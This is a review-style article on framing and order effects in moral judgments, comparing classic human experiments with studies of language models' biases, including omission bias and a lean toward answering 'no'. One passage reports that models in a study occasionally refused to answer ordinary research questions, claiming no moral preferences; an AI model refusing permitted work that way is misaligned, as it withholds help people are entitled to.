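# Framing effects and inconsistency in the moral judgments of language models

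## How wording and order change people's moral judgments, and why a model's might change too

People's moral judgments depend partly on how a question is worded and on which questions came just before it. Psychologists have measured these effects since the early 1980s, and researchers now look for them in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from a huge amount of human writing and will give a moral verdict on almost any case a user describes.

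In the standard example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would probably kill 600. One group chose between Program A, which would save 200 people, and Program B, which had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Another group chose between Program C, under which 400 people would die, and Program D, with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. A and C are the same program described differently, as are B and D, so anyone who prefers A should also prefer C. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reports that 72% of the first group chose A but only 22% of the second chose C.

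A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how a case is described or how the question is asked, while the facts stay the same. The simplest kind is a wording effect, where one word or phrase replaces another, as when "die" replaces "saved" in the disease problem. Psychologists call this example valence framing because one version names the good outcome and the other names the bad one. An order effect is a change in judgment caused by the order of cases, evidence or answer options. Many psychologists count order effects as framing effects, but distinguishing them is useful here because a person or model that gives the same judgment after rewording can still change it after reordering.

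### Save, kill and the trolley cases

The disease problem mixes a moral question with a gamble, so a shift in people's answers could reflect their attitude to risk as much as their ethics. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, used dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. Half the participants read a "kill" wording and half read a "save" wording. The outcomes were the same in both, but the wording strongly influenced the answers.

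One of these dilemmas was the switch case, a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and a lever would send it onto a side track where it would kill one person. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) recounts that more people agree to pull the lever when the question is worded in terms of saving the five than in terms of killing the one, even though both groups know that pulling it would save five people and kill one.

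The switch case has a well-known counterpart, the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, but people generally accept pulling the lever and reject the push. When people judge both cases, the order mainly affects their judgment of the switch case. They are less willing to pull the lever if they have just considered the push, whereas considering the lever first has little effect on how harshly they judge the push.

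In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training in philosophy protects people from order effects. They gave trolley cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral. The switch case averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came after a push or a variant in which a trapdoor drops the victim, a shift from mildly good to mildly bad. The push changed much less, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. The share of participants who gave the switch and the push the same rating was 24% when the switch came first and 45% when the push came first.

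Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found the same asymmetry in 162 people whom they recruited online. The lever became less acceptable after the push, with an effect of d = 0.60, while the push did not detectably change. (Cohen's d is the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of the individual answers. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.)

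Psychologists disagree about what causes this order effect. On one account, the thought of pushing someone sets off an emotional reaction that lingers and affects how people judge the next case. Seeing the switch case first leads people to weigh harms against benefits, but the push then triggers its own emotional reaction, which overrides that reasoning. On the other account, the effect comes from the causal structure of the cases. In the footbridge case, a single causal path runs from the act through the victim's death to the rescue. In the switch case, one path runs from the lever to the rescue and another from the lever to the death. People who see the footbridge case first attend to the path from act to death, so they give more weight to the matching path in the switch case. People who see the switch case first attend to the path that reaches the rescue without passing through a death,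 which has no match in the footbridge case.

To separate the two accounts, Mihailov and colleagues replaced the people with teacups, which should stir little emotion. In their scenarios, someone saved five teacups by breaking one, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing the cup. The order effect persisted when participants judged whether to break the cup, which counts against the emotional account. But the effect now went in both directions, as participants judged diverting the train to be worse after considering throwing (d = 0.45) and throwing to be better after considering diverting (d = 0.27). When a different group judged whether the act broke a household rule against breaking teacups, the experimenters found no order effect. The results favor the causal account, but it does not predict the two-way shift, which Mihailov and colleagues say they cannot explain.

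The order of dilemmas doesn't always matter. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's second study, it affected the answers in one series but had no major effect in two others. Order can also affect judgments when lives are not at stake. Demaree-Cotton describes a 1996 experiment by Haidt and Baron in which participants read about a man who lies about a defect to sell his car. Of those who read the story first with a stranger as the buyer and last with a friend, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read the versions in the opposite order.

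### What expertise and reflection do

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which moral cases such as trolley problems were presented changed the judgments of professional philosophers and two comparison groups by similar amounts. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse.

The 2015 study looked for conditions under which the effect would shrink. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took roughly twice as long over the trolley cases, but their order effects were no smaller. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew the trolley problem and the related doctrine of double effect (the principle that using a death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect),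 and 20% claimed expertise on them. Neither familiarity nor claimed expertise reduced the order effects. Professors specialising in ethics showed a larger shift than other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about it.

The same people answered versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% of those who saw the "die" wording first chose the gamble, compared with 32% of those who saw the "saved" wording first. For the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. The wording affected these participants, some of whom considered themselves experts on framing effects, about as much as it affected Tversky and Kahneman's.

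Mandel's 2014 argument, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss, is a serious objection to calling this a mistake. Mandel suggests that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The two descriptions would then state different facts, and it may be rational to prefer the sure option in the first and the gamble in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording would have the same effect wherever the problem appeared in the questionnaire. But answers to the second problem, which had the opposite wording, were closer to an even split than answers to the first. This is good evidence that a literal reading of the numbers doesn't fully explain the effect, though some participants may still have read the sentences as Mandel proposes.

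The objection applies more strongly to *Wording effects in moral judgments*, in which online participants judged 15 vignettes with one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy", but part of that difference may come from what the words mean, since an act can be wrong without anybody forbidding it or the person who did it deserving blame. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, comes closer to changing only the procedure. Across six studies with 719 participants, people's judgments of which of two actions was more moral could reverse when the method of asking changed, though the methods should in principle give the same ranking.

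### How large the effect is

Experiments tend to become famous because their results are striking, so the pooled evidence matters more than any one of them. McDonald and colleagues collected 109 articles on valence framing in moral judgment, with 146 experiments and 49,564 participants. When separate groups saw the two wordings, the average effect was d = 0.50. By a standard conversion, this is equivalent to, for example, 61% approval in one group and 39% in the other. The original disease result, 72% against 22%, converts to a d of about 1.2, well over twice the pooled figure.

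Even 0.50 is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were largely missing from the published record, and suspiciously many results fell right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues corrected for this with a method called trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. After they added 93, the effect remained, but the estimate fell to d = 0.22, or roughly 55% against 45%. The method assumes that missing studies caused the uneven scatter, but other differences between small and large studies could also cause it, so 0.22 is better read as a cautious estimate than as the true value.

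The effect also varied between experiments far more than chance would produce. It was somewhat larger in the original disease problem (d = 0.55) than in the other scenarios combined (d = 0.46). Little else that McDonald and colleagues tested made a difference. The effect was about as large in students as in other people, and about as large online as in laboratories. It was only slightly smaller in scenarios without any risk to life.

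A gap between groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. Demaree-Cotton treats the 22-point gap in the car story as a 22% chance that order settled a given person's judgment. This works only if everyone who shifts does so in the same direction. If the new order moved 30% of people one way and 8% the other, the groups would still differ by 22 points, but 38% of individuals would have changed their verdict. McDonald and colleagues criticise the subtraction method for this sort of reason, in a dispute over whether framing makes moral intuitions unreliable. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make the related point that experiments with separate groups cannot by themselves reveal the extent of the effect, and they showed the same people both versions of four kinds of framing. A drawback of that design is that people can remember the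 first version when they see the second.

### How often people disagree with themselves

Some of the change in people's answers comes from causes other than wording or order. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people six dilemmas, each about causing one death to save five others, and repeated the questions six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Only the characters' names changed between sessions, to make participants less likely to notice the repetition.

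About half of the ratings (49%) changed. Most changed only in degree, but 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, from favouring the act to opposing it or the reverse. These ratings moved by 3.6 points on average, half the length of the scale. The reversal rate ranged from 8% for a dilemma about organ transplants to 20% for one about gas, and the footbridge case, at 10%, was among the steadier ones. Across the six dilemmas, 54% of participants had at least one reversal. The overall correlation between the two sessions was 0.66, similar to that of other moral questionnaires.

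Reflection explains little of the instability in people's judgments. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session, and the final sample included 241 people. Changes based on reasons ought to last, but people who had switched between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch again. Only 16% reported changing their mind about any scenario through thought or discussion, and they accounted for under a fifth of the changes. Carelessness may explain some of the instability, since people filling in an online form for a dollar may not treat a dilemma as they would in life.

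The 14% matters for any comparison with a model because a reversal in one person's answers is weak evidence of a framing effect when one judgment in seven would have reversed anyway. Random reversals don't explain the group results, though, because they go in both directions and largely cancel in an average, while changing "saved" to "die" moves most of the people who change their answers in the same direction.

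### How a model produces a verdict, and how to measure it

A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers and on ratings of its own answers. This turns it into an assistant that replies to questions instead of continuing them.

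When a user asks an assistant whether to pull the lever, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, then repeats the process for each token that follows. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely token. At a temperature of zero the software always picks that token, but at ordinary settings the same question can produce "yes" on one run and "no" on the next. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and because that reasoning varies from run to run, the verdict can vary too.

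For this reason, we learn little from a single answer. The choice probability is more informative. It is the share of repeated samples that give a particular answer, or the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the model approves of pulling the lever in 70 of 100 runs, the choice probability for approval is about 0.7. A framing effect then appears as a difference in choice probability between two wordings.

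Many studies instead report a flip rate, the share of cases in which a change to the prompt changes the verdict. This measure is simple but easy to misread, because some verdicts would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. The noise floor is the rate at which a model's verdict changes when the experimenter repeats the identical prompt. It is the counterpart of the 14% for people, although the comparison is loose because the model keeps no memory of the earlier run and has no week of other experiences in between.

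A raw flip rate can be misleading because a model's verdicts may also vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose that a model approves with probability p under one wording and q under another, and is sampled once under each. The two verdicts differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two samples under the same wording would differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first wording or 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two noise floors from the flip rate leaves exactly (p − q)². With p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, the flip rate is 54% and the average noise floor is 45%, so a framing effect of 30 percentage points appears as an excess of only 9. Reporting only the 54% makes the model look far too sensitive to rewording, while reporting only the 9 points makes a fairly large effect look small. At a temperature of zero, the same model would approve every time under the first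 wording and disapprove every time under the second, so the noise floor would be near zero and the verdict would always flip.

Researchers also put the same dilemma to a model in several phrasings, or with the answer options in both orders, and average the choice probabilities. This removes quirks such as a preference for whichever option is labelled A. It also hides any framing effect between the phrasings, so it is useful for studying what a model favours overall but not how much wording changes its choices.

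An experimenter can test both wordings on the same model, hundreds of times each, because every run can start from a blank conversation with no memory of the others. This gives experiments on models a clear advantage over human studies, since it mostly removes the problem of comparing separate groups.

### Three explanations and what they predict

Finding that a model's verdicts change with wording settles very little, since at least three different things could lie behind the change.

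One possible explanation is learned sensitivity, meaning that the model has learned how human judgment varies with context. People write differently about deaths and about rescues, and a model that predicts their writing well would pick this up. If this explanation is right, a model's judgments should shift on the same items as people's do, and in the same direction. The test has to compare individual items, because a model could match the average human shift while shifting on quite different dilemmas. The trolley cases are a demanding test because order affects people's judgments of one case much more than the other. A model with learned sensitivity should judge pulling the lever more harshly after considering the push, but its judgment of the push should stay about the same regardless of order. A model that simply moves every answer closer to the previous one would change both judgments.

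Another explanation is surface noise, meaning that verdicts vary with features of the text that have no systematic link to human judgment. These could be the punctuation, the label on an option, or a synonym that happened to appear in different contexts in the training text. If this is right, the model's shifts will be unrelated to people's. Its verdicts will change on items where people's don't, and where both change, they will shift in the same direction about half the time. The model could still have a steady moral outlook underneath. If surface noise is the only cause of the shifts, averaging over many equivalent prompts should remove it and leave a consistent set of priorities.

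The remaining possibility is that the model has no stable view, meaning that no single set of moral priorities lies behind its verdicts. Experimenters can test for this by checking whether the model ranks values consistently. A model that ranks preventing harm above keeping promises, and keeping promises above loyalty, should also rank preventing harm above loyalty, and the ranking should hold when the story moves from an office to a hospital. If the model has no stable view, no ranking will hold across contexts, however many samples an experimenter takes. Experimenters need to choose the contexts carefully, because a sensible person may put loyalty first at home and honesty first in court, and a change of ranking made for a good reason doesn't indicate instability.

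These explanations can all be true of the same model. It could respond as people do to the disease problem, react to stray punctuation elsewhere, and have no overall ranking of values in either case. An invented example shows why learned sensitivity and the lack of a stable view are especially compatible.

Suppose the training text contains many people's verdicts on one dilemma, half responding to one wording and half to another. Under the first wording 70% of people approve, and under the second 40% do. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to what people wrote, so the best predictor gives approval a probability of 70% after the first wording and 40% after the second. A model that gave the average, 55%, after both would predict the text less well. The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true continuation. It averages 0.642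 per verdict for the model that distinguishes the wordings and 0.688 for the one that doesn't. The difference is small, but training consists of reducing such differences over a vast number of examples.

So in this example, learning to predict text is enough to push a model to reproduce the framing effect, and a model without the effect would predict the text less well. The 70 is the share of a crowd that approved, and each person in the crowd may have held a firm view. A model that answers in these proportions has learned how the crowd splits under each wording, but it need not have a view of its own about the dilemma. Observing 70 and 40 would therefore be evidence for learned sensitivity, but not evidence against the model having no stable view. Observing 55 and 55 would be evidence against learned sensitivity for that dilemma.

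Real models differ from the example in two ways that complicate the predictions. The first is post-training, which comes after training on text prediction and has other goals. Raters may prefer cautious answers, or developers may train a model to avoid endorsing harm, and either could change the model's verdicts under one wording more than under the other. Post-training may therefore create a framing effect that neither the base model nor people show, and some comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest this. It could also reduce an effect that the base model had learned. Comparing an assistant's answers with those of human participants doesn't show which stage of training produced a match or mismatch.

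Memorisation is the other complication. The disease problem and the trolley cases appear in textbooks, lecture notes and thousands of web pages, usually with the standard result and an explanation that the two versions are equivalent. A model may have learned this material, and could then either repeat the typical human answer for each wording or recognise the test and give matching answers. Neither response would show how it treats a new case. The philosophers were still susceptible despite their familiarity with such cases, but a philosopher who knows the disease problem is still reacting to it, whereas a model may be completing a well-known passage.

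The human evidence suggests a way to check whether a model has memorised the disease problem. McDonald and colleagues compared the original problem with versions that changed the number of lives or replaced the disease with another catastrophe, and found almost identical effects (d = 0.54 and d = 0.53). People respond to the problem's structure much more than to these details. If a model shows the human pattern for 600 people and a disease but not for 450 people and a burst dam, memorisation is the more likely explanation for the match.

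## Models given the dilemmas used on people

The most direct way to compare a model with people is to give it the text people read in an experiment and ask it the same question. In such comparisons, models' verdicts have shifted about as much as people's did, shifted the same way but further, and changed where people's stayed the same, sometimes in a single study.

### Omission bias and the pull toward "no"

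Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative US sample of 285 people and to four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to answer as a participant would, and others asked it for advice. Dolan (2025), in a news report on the study titled *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, writes that nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems, which set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set the greater good against a moral rule, including cases of medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

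In the collective action problems, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the moral dilemmas, they usually recommended doing nothing, also more often than people did. The models thus exaggerated a human tendency called omission bias, which means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting. Dolan adds that the models favoured inaction whether or not the action would break a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore can't easily explain the result, because it would favour inaction only when acting meant breaking a rule.

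A second tendency, yes–no bias, is to give the same word, usually "no", even when the question is reversed so that the word endorses the opposite act. It can look just like omission bias if the experimenter asks the question in only one form. 404 Media's article on the research, *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. If the question is whether you leave the meeting to help, "no" fits both biases, because it is the favoured word and it also keeps you where you are. If the question is whether you stay in the meeting rather than help, someone who favours inaction answers "yes", while someone drawn to the word "no" still answers "no" and so endorses leaving to help.

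Reversing the question doesn't show whether someone favours staying because they prefer inaction or because they think the meeting matters more than the roommate. To find out, an experimenter has to change which choice counts as doing nothing. For example, if the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate, helping means staying where you are. The table shows the answers each tendency would produce on its own.

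| Question | Firm view that helping matters more | Omission bias | Bias toward "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave the meeting to help? | Yes | No | No |
| On the call: do you stay in the meeting rather than help? | No | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you stay and help? | Yes | Yes | No |
| With the roommate: do you go to the meeting rather than help? | No | No | No |

Real answers mix these tendencies, but arithmetic can separate them. Suppose that a model on the call says "yes" to leaving in 20% of runs and "yes" to staying in 60%, so it endorses leaving 20% of the time under the first wording and 40% under the second. The 20-point gap measures the bias toward answering "no", and the average, 30%, is the model's support for leaving once that bias cancels out. If the same averaging gives 80% support for helping when the model starts out beside the roommate, the 50-point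 difference in support is the omission bias.

Cheung and colleagues used reversed questions of this kind in a second, preregistered study with 474 people. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also leaned toward "no", but people did not. A third preregistered study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

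404 Media reports the size of the omission bias and the yes–no bias. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but when it required only inaction they chose it 99.25% of the time on average, so none can have been below 97%. The omission bias was therefore close to 50 percentage points in the models and close to zero in people. On the Reddit dilemmas, the yes–no bias was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models.

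Dolan reports that people showed neither bias in the everyday dilemmas, though they do favour inaction in many of the classic ones. The models' omission bias therefore exaggerates a human tendency in the classic dilemmas but has no human counterpart in the everyday ones. The finding that models are more altruistic than people also depends on which dilemmas are used. These models would look almost perfectly altruistic in an experiment where helping always meant doing nothing, but about average in one where helping always required action.

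GPT-4o may have been free of the yes–no bias, at least on the classic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, named it as the exception in its version of the second study, and the abstract of the final paper attributes the bias to "most" models. But GPT-4o doesn't seem to have been an exception on the everyday dilemmas, where even the least affected of the four models showed about twice as much bias as people did.

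A model could have learned to favour inaction from people, and later training could then have strengthened that bias. The bias towards answering "no" is harder to explain this way, because people show little sign of it. A fourth study by Cheung and colleagues suggests that both biases arise in post-training.

### The same bias in newer models

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models for the yes–no bias, using 20 established dilemmas, many of them from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Huang ran several of the models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials. Each model had to say whether it approved of a course of action and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposed it. On Huang's scale, −1 means the model always says "no", +1 means it always says "yes", and 0 means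 the choice of question makes no difference on average.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74. These were the largest biases in the study, although Huang notes both models gave fewer usable answers than planned. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 of Sonnet's score and −0.40 of Haiku's. The rest came from a preference for whichever option appeared last, which was "no" in the standard version.

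Other new models seemed to have no such problem. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning scored −0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, Luna scored +0.42, meaning it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, approving when asked if it approved and opposing when asked if it opposed. In an ordinary yes/no question, a pull toward agreeing and a pull away from the word "yes" can cancel out, so a model with both biases could pass the leave-or-stay test.

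Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases of every kind, but neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how biased it was. All 23 configurations showed at least one bias that was statistically distinguishable from zero. The "no" bias of the 2024 models has therefore survived in some of their successors, disappeared in others, and been replaced in a few by a tendency to agree.

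Huang did not collect new human answers to the reversed questions, so the experiment can't show how these models compare with people. It also can't show whether newer models still favour inaction, because Huang scored each answer by whether it endorsed the course with the better balance of costs and benefits, and that course requires action in only some of the dilemmas.

### Judging a stranger by profession

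The clearest contrast between people and models on order effects comes from Vitali and Banaji's *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), which repeated experiments that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji published in 2019. In one of the original experiments, participants learned that a man and a woman had each done something typical of a particular job, such as carving up a pig. They then read that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be the butcher, and rated that statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. Some read about the man first and others about the woman, which should make no difference.

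The experiment covered butchers, firefighters and construction workers. Order had no significant effect on the ratings of 604 people (η² = 0.002), but it clearly affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet (η² = 0.116) and GPT-4o (η² = 0.269), each of which gave 630 responses. η² is the share of the variation in ratings that order accounts for, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The effect of order in the models also depended heavily on the profession, with an interaction η² of 0.285 for Claude and 0.377 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.002 for people.

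Order accounted for about 60 times as large a share of the variation in Claude's ratings as in people's, and over 130 times as large a share in GPT-4o's. Most of that difference arises because the models' ratings varied so little, which makes a shift of any given size a larger share of the variation. People's ratings of each profession had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, while the standard deviations for Claude ranged from 0.14 to 0.90.

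The size of each shift can be calculated from the published statistics. On the seven-point scale, order moved the average rating by roughly 0.16 points in people, 0.33 in Claude and 0.58 in GPT-4o. The margin of error on the human figure is about 0.26 either way, so people could have an order effect as large as Claude's average without this experiment detecting it. The interaction between order and profession is better evidence of a real difference between people and the models. For any one profession, order typically moved Claude's rating by about 0.65 points and GPT-4o's by about 0.95.

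People rated Person X's statement similarly for all three professions, but Claude condemned it most for the butcher and least for the firefighter, while GPT-4o condemned it most for the firefighter. This looks more like surface noise than learned sensitivity, because two models that had learned the human pattern should not differ so much from it or from each other.

In an earlier version about doctors, order affected neither people nor models. But 99.5% of Claude's responses gave the lowest possible rating on all four qualities, so its result is not evidence of stability. Those ratings could not go lower, and an order effect would have shown only if it was strong enough to raise them.

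Vitali and Banaji found a different order effect that people and models do share. Both estimated the probability that a man or woman who had performed surgery was the doctor rather than the nurse. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery, either before or after this main question. The order affected the main estimates of GPT-4o (r = 0.54) and Claude (r = 0.74) more than people's (r = 0.33). Here r ranges from 0, if neither order tends to produce higher answers, to 1, if every answer given in one order is higher than every answer given in the other.

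When the question about percentages came first, all 210 of Claude's answers were 100%, and when it came last the median was 95%. This difference of about five points produced a very high effect size (r), partly because one set of answers didn't vary at all. When Vitali and Banaji replaced the doctor and nurse with a pilot and a flight attendant, the order of the questions still affected both models but no longer affected people.

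### The order of evidence in criminal cases

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one model came close to the human result when judging criminal cases. The study used six simplified Polish cases, each with one block of evidence suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. People and models rated the probability that the defendant was guilty from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). In half the conditions, they also gave a rating after the first block. The human data came from an earlier study in which 120 judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople gave 715 final ratings. Each model gave 720.

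| Who rated the cases | Innocence evidence last | Guilt evidence last | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, final rating only | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, with an earlier rating | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o, final rating only | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, with an earlier rating | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, final rating only | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, with an earlier rating | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

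People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave higher ratings when the evidence of guilt came last. Averaged over the two rating procedures, the shift was about as large in GPT-4o (1.5 points) as in people (1.3), but much smaller in the newer GPT-5.2 (0.4).

The effect of giving an earlier rating was less similar to the effect in people. In people, an earlier rating strengthened the influence of the last block of evidence, so final ratings fell when that block suggested innocence and rose when it suggested guilt. In GPT-4o, an earlier rating raised the final rating by 0.7 points in one order and 1.3 in the other. GPT-5.2 was closer to people. Its final rating rose when guilt evidence came last but hardly changed when innocence evidence did.

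Bessis and colleagues tried to reduce these effects with three different prompts, telling the model to act as a legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its judgment. Only the instruction to reason carefully reliably reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by about 0.3 points, and the effect remained significant under every prompt. Random variation in the models' answers is unlikely to explain the effects, because the average ratings in each condition stayed almost the same when the experimenters lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2.

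GPT-4o's match with people is some evidence for learned sensitivity. A simpler possible explanation is that the model gives extra weight to whatever it read last, in any kind of text, which would produce the same shift without it having learned anything about how people judge guilt. The comparison also uses averages across six cases, so it doesn't show that people and GPT-4o shifted most on the same ones. And the judgments were about whether the defendant committed the crime, which is a matter of fact, so the result may not carry over to judgments of right and wrong.

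### How uniform answers distort the comparison

Models of the GPT-3.5 generation already showed one well-known pattern in human moral judgment. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios from earlier psychological research to 30 people and two early models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, to see whether readers could tell the moral judgments of people and models apart. In some of the moral scenarios, called "personal", the participant would be directly involved in the harm, as in pushing someone off a footbridge. Others were "impersonal", like the switch version of the trolley problem. People and both models were more willing to sacrifice someone for the greater good in the impersonal scenarios. This is not a framing effect in the strict sense, because pushing someone and flipping a switch are different acts.

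The difference between the two kinds of scenario was d = 0.69 in people, 2.23 in davinci-002 and 12.11 in davinci-003. A d of 0.8 counts as large, so a d of 12 suggests a problem with the comparison. This measure is the gap divided by the spread of the answers. Approval rates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, so the spread in davinci-003's answers was at most about 8 points and could have been far smaller. The models reproduced the human pattern and probably exaggerated it, but by how much is unclear from these numbers.

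The spread of answers has different sources in people and in models. Much of the spread among 30 people comes from their differing convictions, whereas 30 runs of one model are more like one person answering the same question 30 times. Dividing the shift by the spread therefore measures the human shift against disagreement among people, and the model's shift against the model's own inconsistency. A fairer comparison uses the shift itself, in points on the scale or in the share of answers that changed.

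Statistical significance has a similar weakness. In the criminal cases, the F statistic for order, which compares the effect of order with unexplained variation, was 425 for GPT-4o and 54 for people, even though GPT-4o's shift was only about 16% larger. The two analyses differed in some details, so the F values are only roughly comparable. An experimenter can also run a model as many times as the budget allows, until even a tiny shift is significant.

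Comparing raw shifts doesn't entirely remove the problem, because a decisive respondent can have a large bias that shows up only in close cases. Huang describes this with a formula in which the probability that the model endorses a course of action is σ((θ + m)/s) under one wording and σ((θ − m)/s) under the other. Here θ is how far the model leans toward that course, from −1 to 1, m is how much the wording pushes it, and s sets how gradually the answer changes with θ. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability.

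Suppose the wording pushes two respondents equally (m = 0.1), but one is decisive (s = 0.05) and the other hesitant (s = 0.5). On a dilemma where they lean neither way, changing the wording raises the decisive respondent's probability of endorsing the action from 12% to 88%, and the hesitant one's from 45% to 55%. If both lean clearly toward the action (θ = 0.5), the hesitant respondent's probability still changes by 8 points, but the decisive one endorses the action almost every time under either wording. The choice of dilemmas therefore determines whether the decisive respondent looks far more or far less biased than the hesitant one.

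The models Huang tested varied widely in this respect, with s ranging from 0.03 to 0.95. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased on average because it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, but Huang's fit suggests that it had two sizeable biases in opposite directions, one toward the word "no" and one toward whichever option came first.

### What familiar materials do

Experimenters often keep the exact wording used with people so that the comparison is fair. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Sonnet received the same questions, options and rating scales as the human participants. One drawback is that the models occasionally refused to answer on the grounds that they had no moral preferences, and the experimenters then had to tell them to pick an option. Another is that a dilemma in its original wording is more likely to have been in the model's training data.

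Huang thinks it plausible that the tested models saw the dilemmas in training. Garcia and colleagues used scenarios that psychologists had reused for years, and posts on "Am I the Asshole?" have replies that judge the author. Memorisation could therefore explain part of any agreement between the models' judgments and people's.

Memorisation of human results is a much poorer explanation for biases that people lack. The people in Cheung and colleagues' studies did not choose the altruistic option 99% of the time just because it required no action, and they did not share the models' lean toward "no". GPT-4o's match with people in the criminal cases is also unlikely to come from memory of the original experiment, because Bessis and colleagues tested the May 2024 version and the human study came out in 2025.

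## Changes to the question's format

A question's format includes the labels on its answer options, the order of those options and the wording used to request a verdict. Labels and order carry no moral information, so changing them should not change a model's verdict if its judgment is firm. A change in wording might justify a different verdict, because two questions that look interchangeable can differ slightly in meaning.

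### The self-driving-car dilemmas

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) borrowed the design of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In one scenario, the car either drives on and kills three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerves into a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The prompt labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better for autonomous driving. Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios and gave them to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-4 received 10,000 because of the cost.

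Takemoto measured each preference as a difference in probability. The preference for saving more lives, for example, was how much more often a model spared the larger group than the smaller one, averaged over the scenarios' other features. Most of the models favoured people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as humans do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to human preferences overall, though GPT-4's preferences were often stronger than humans'.

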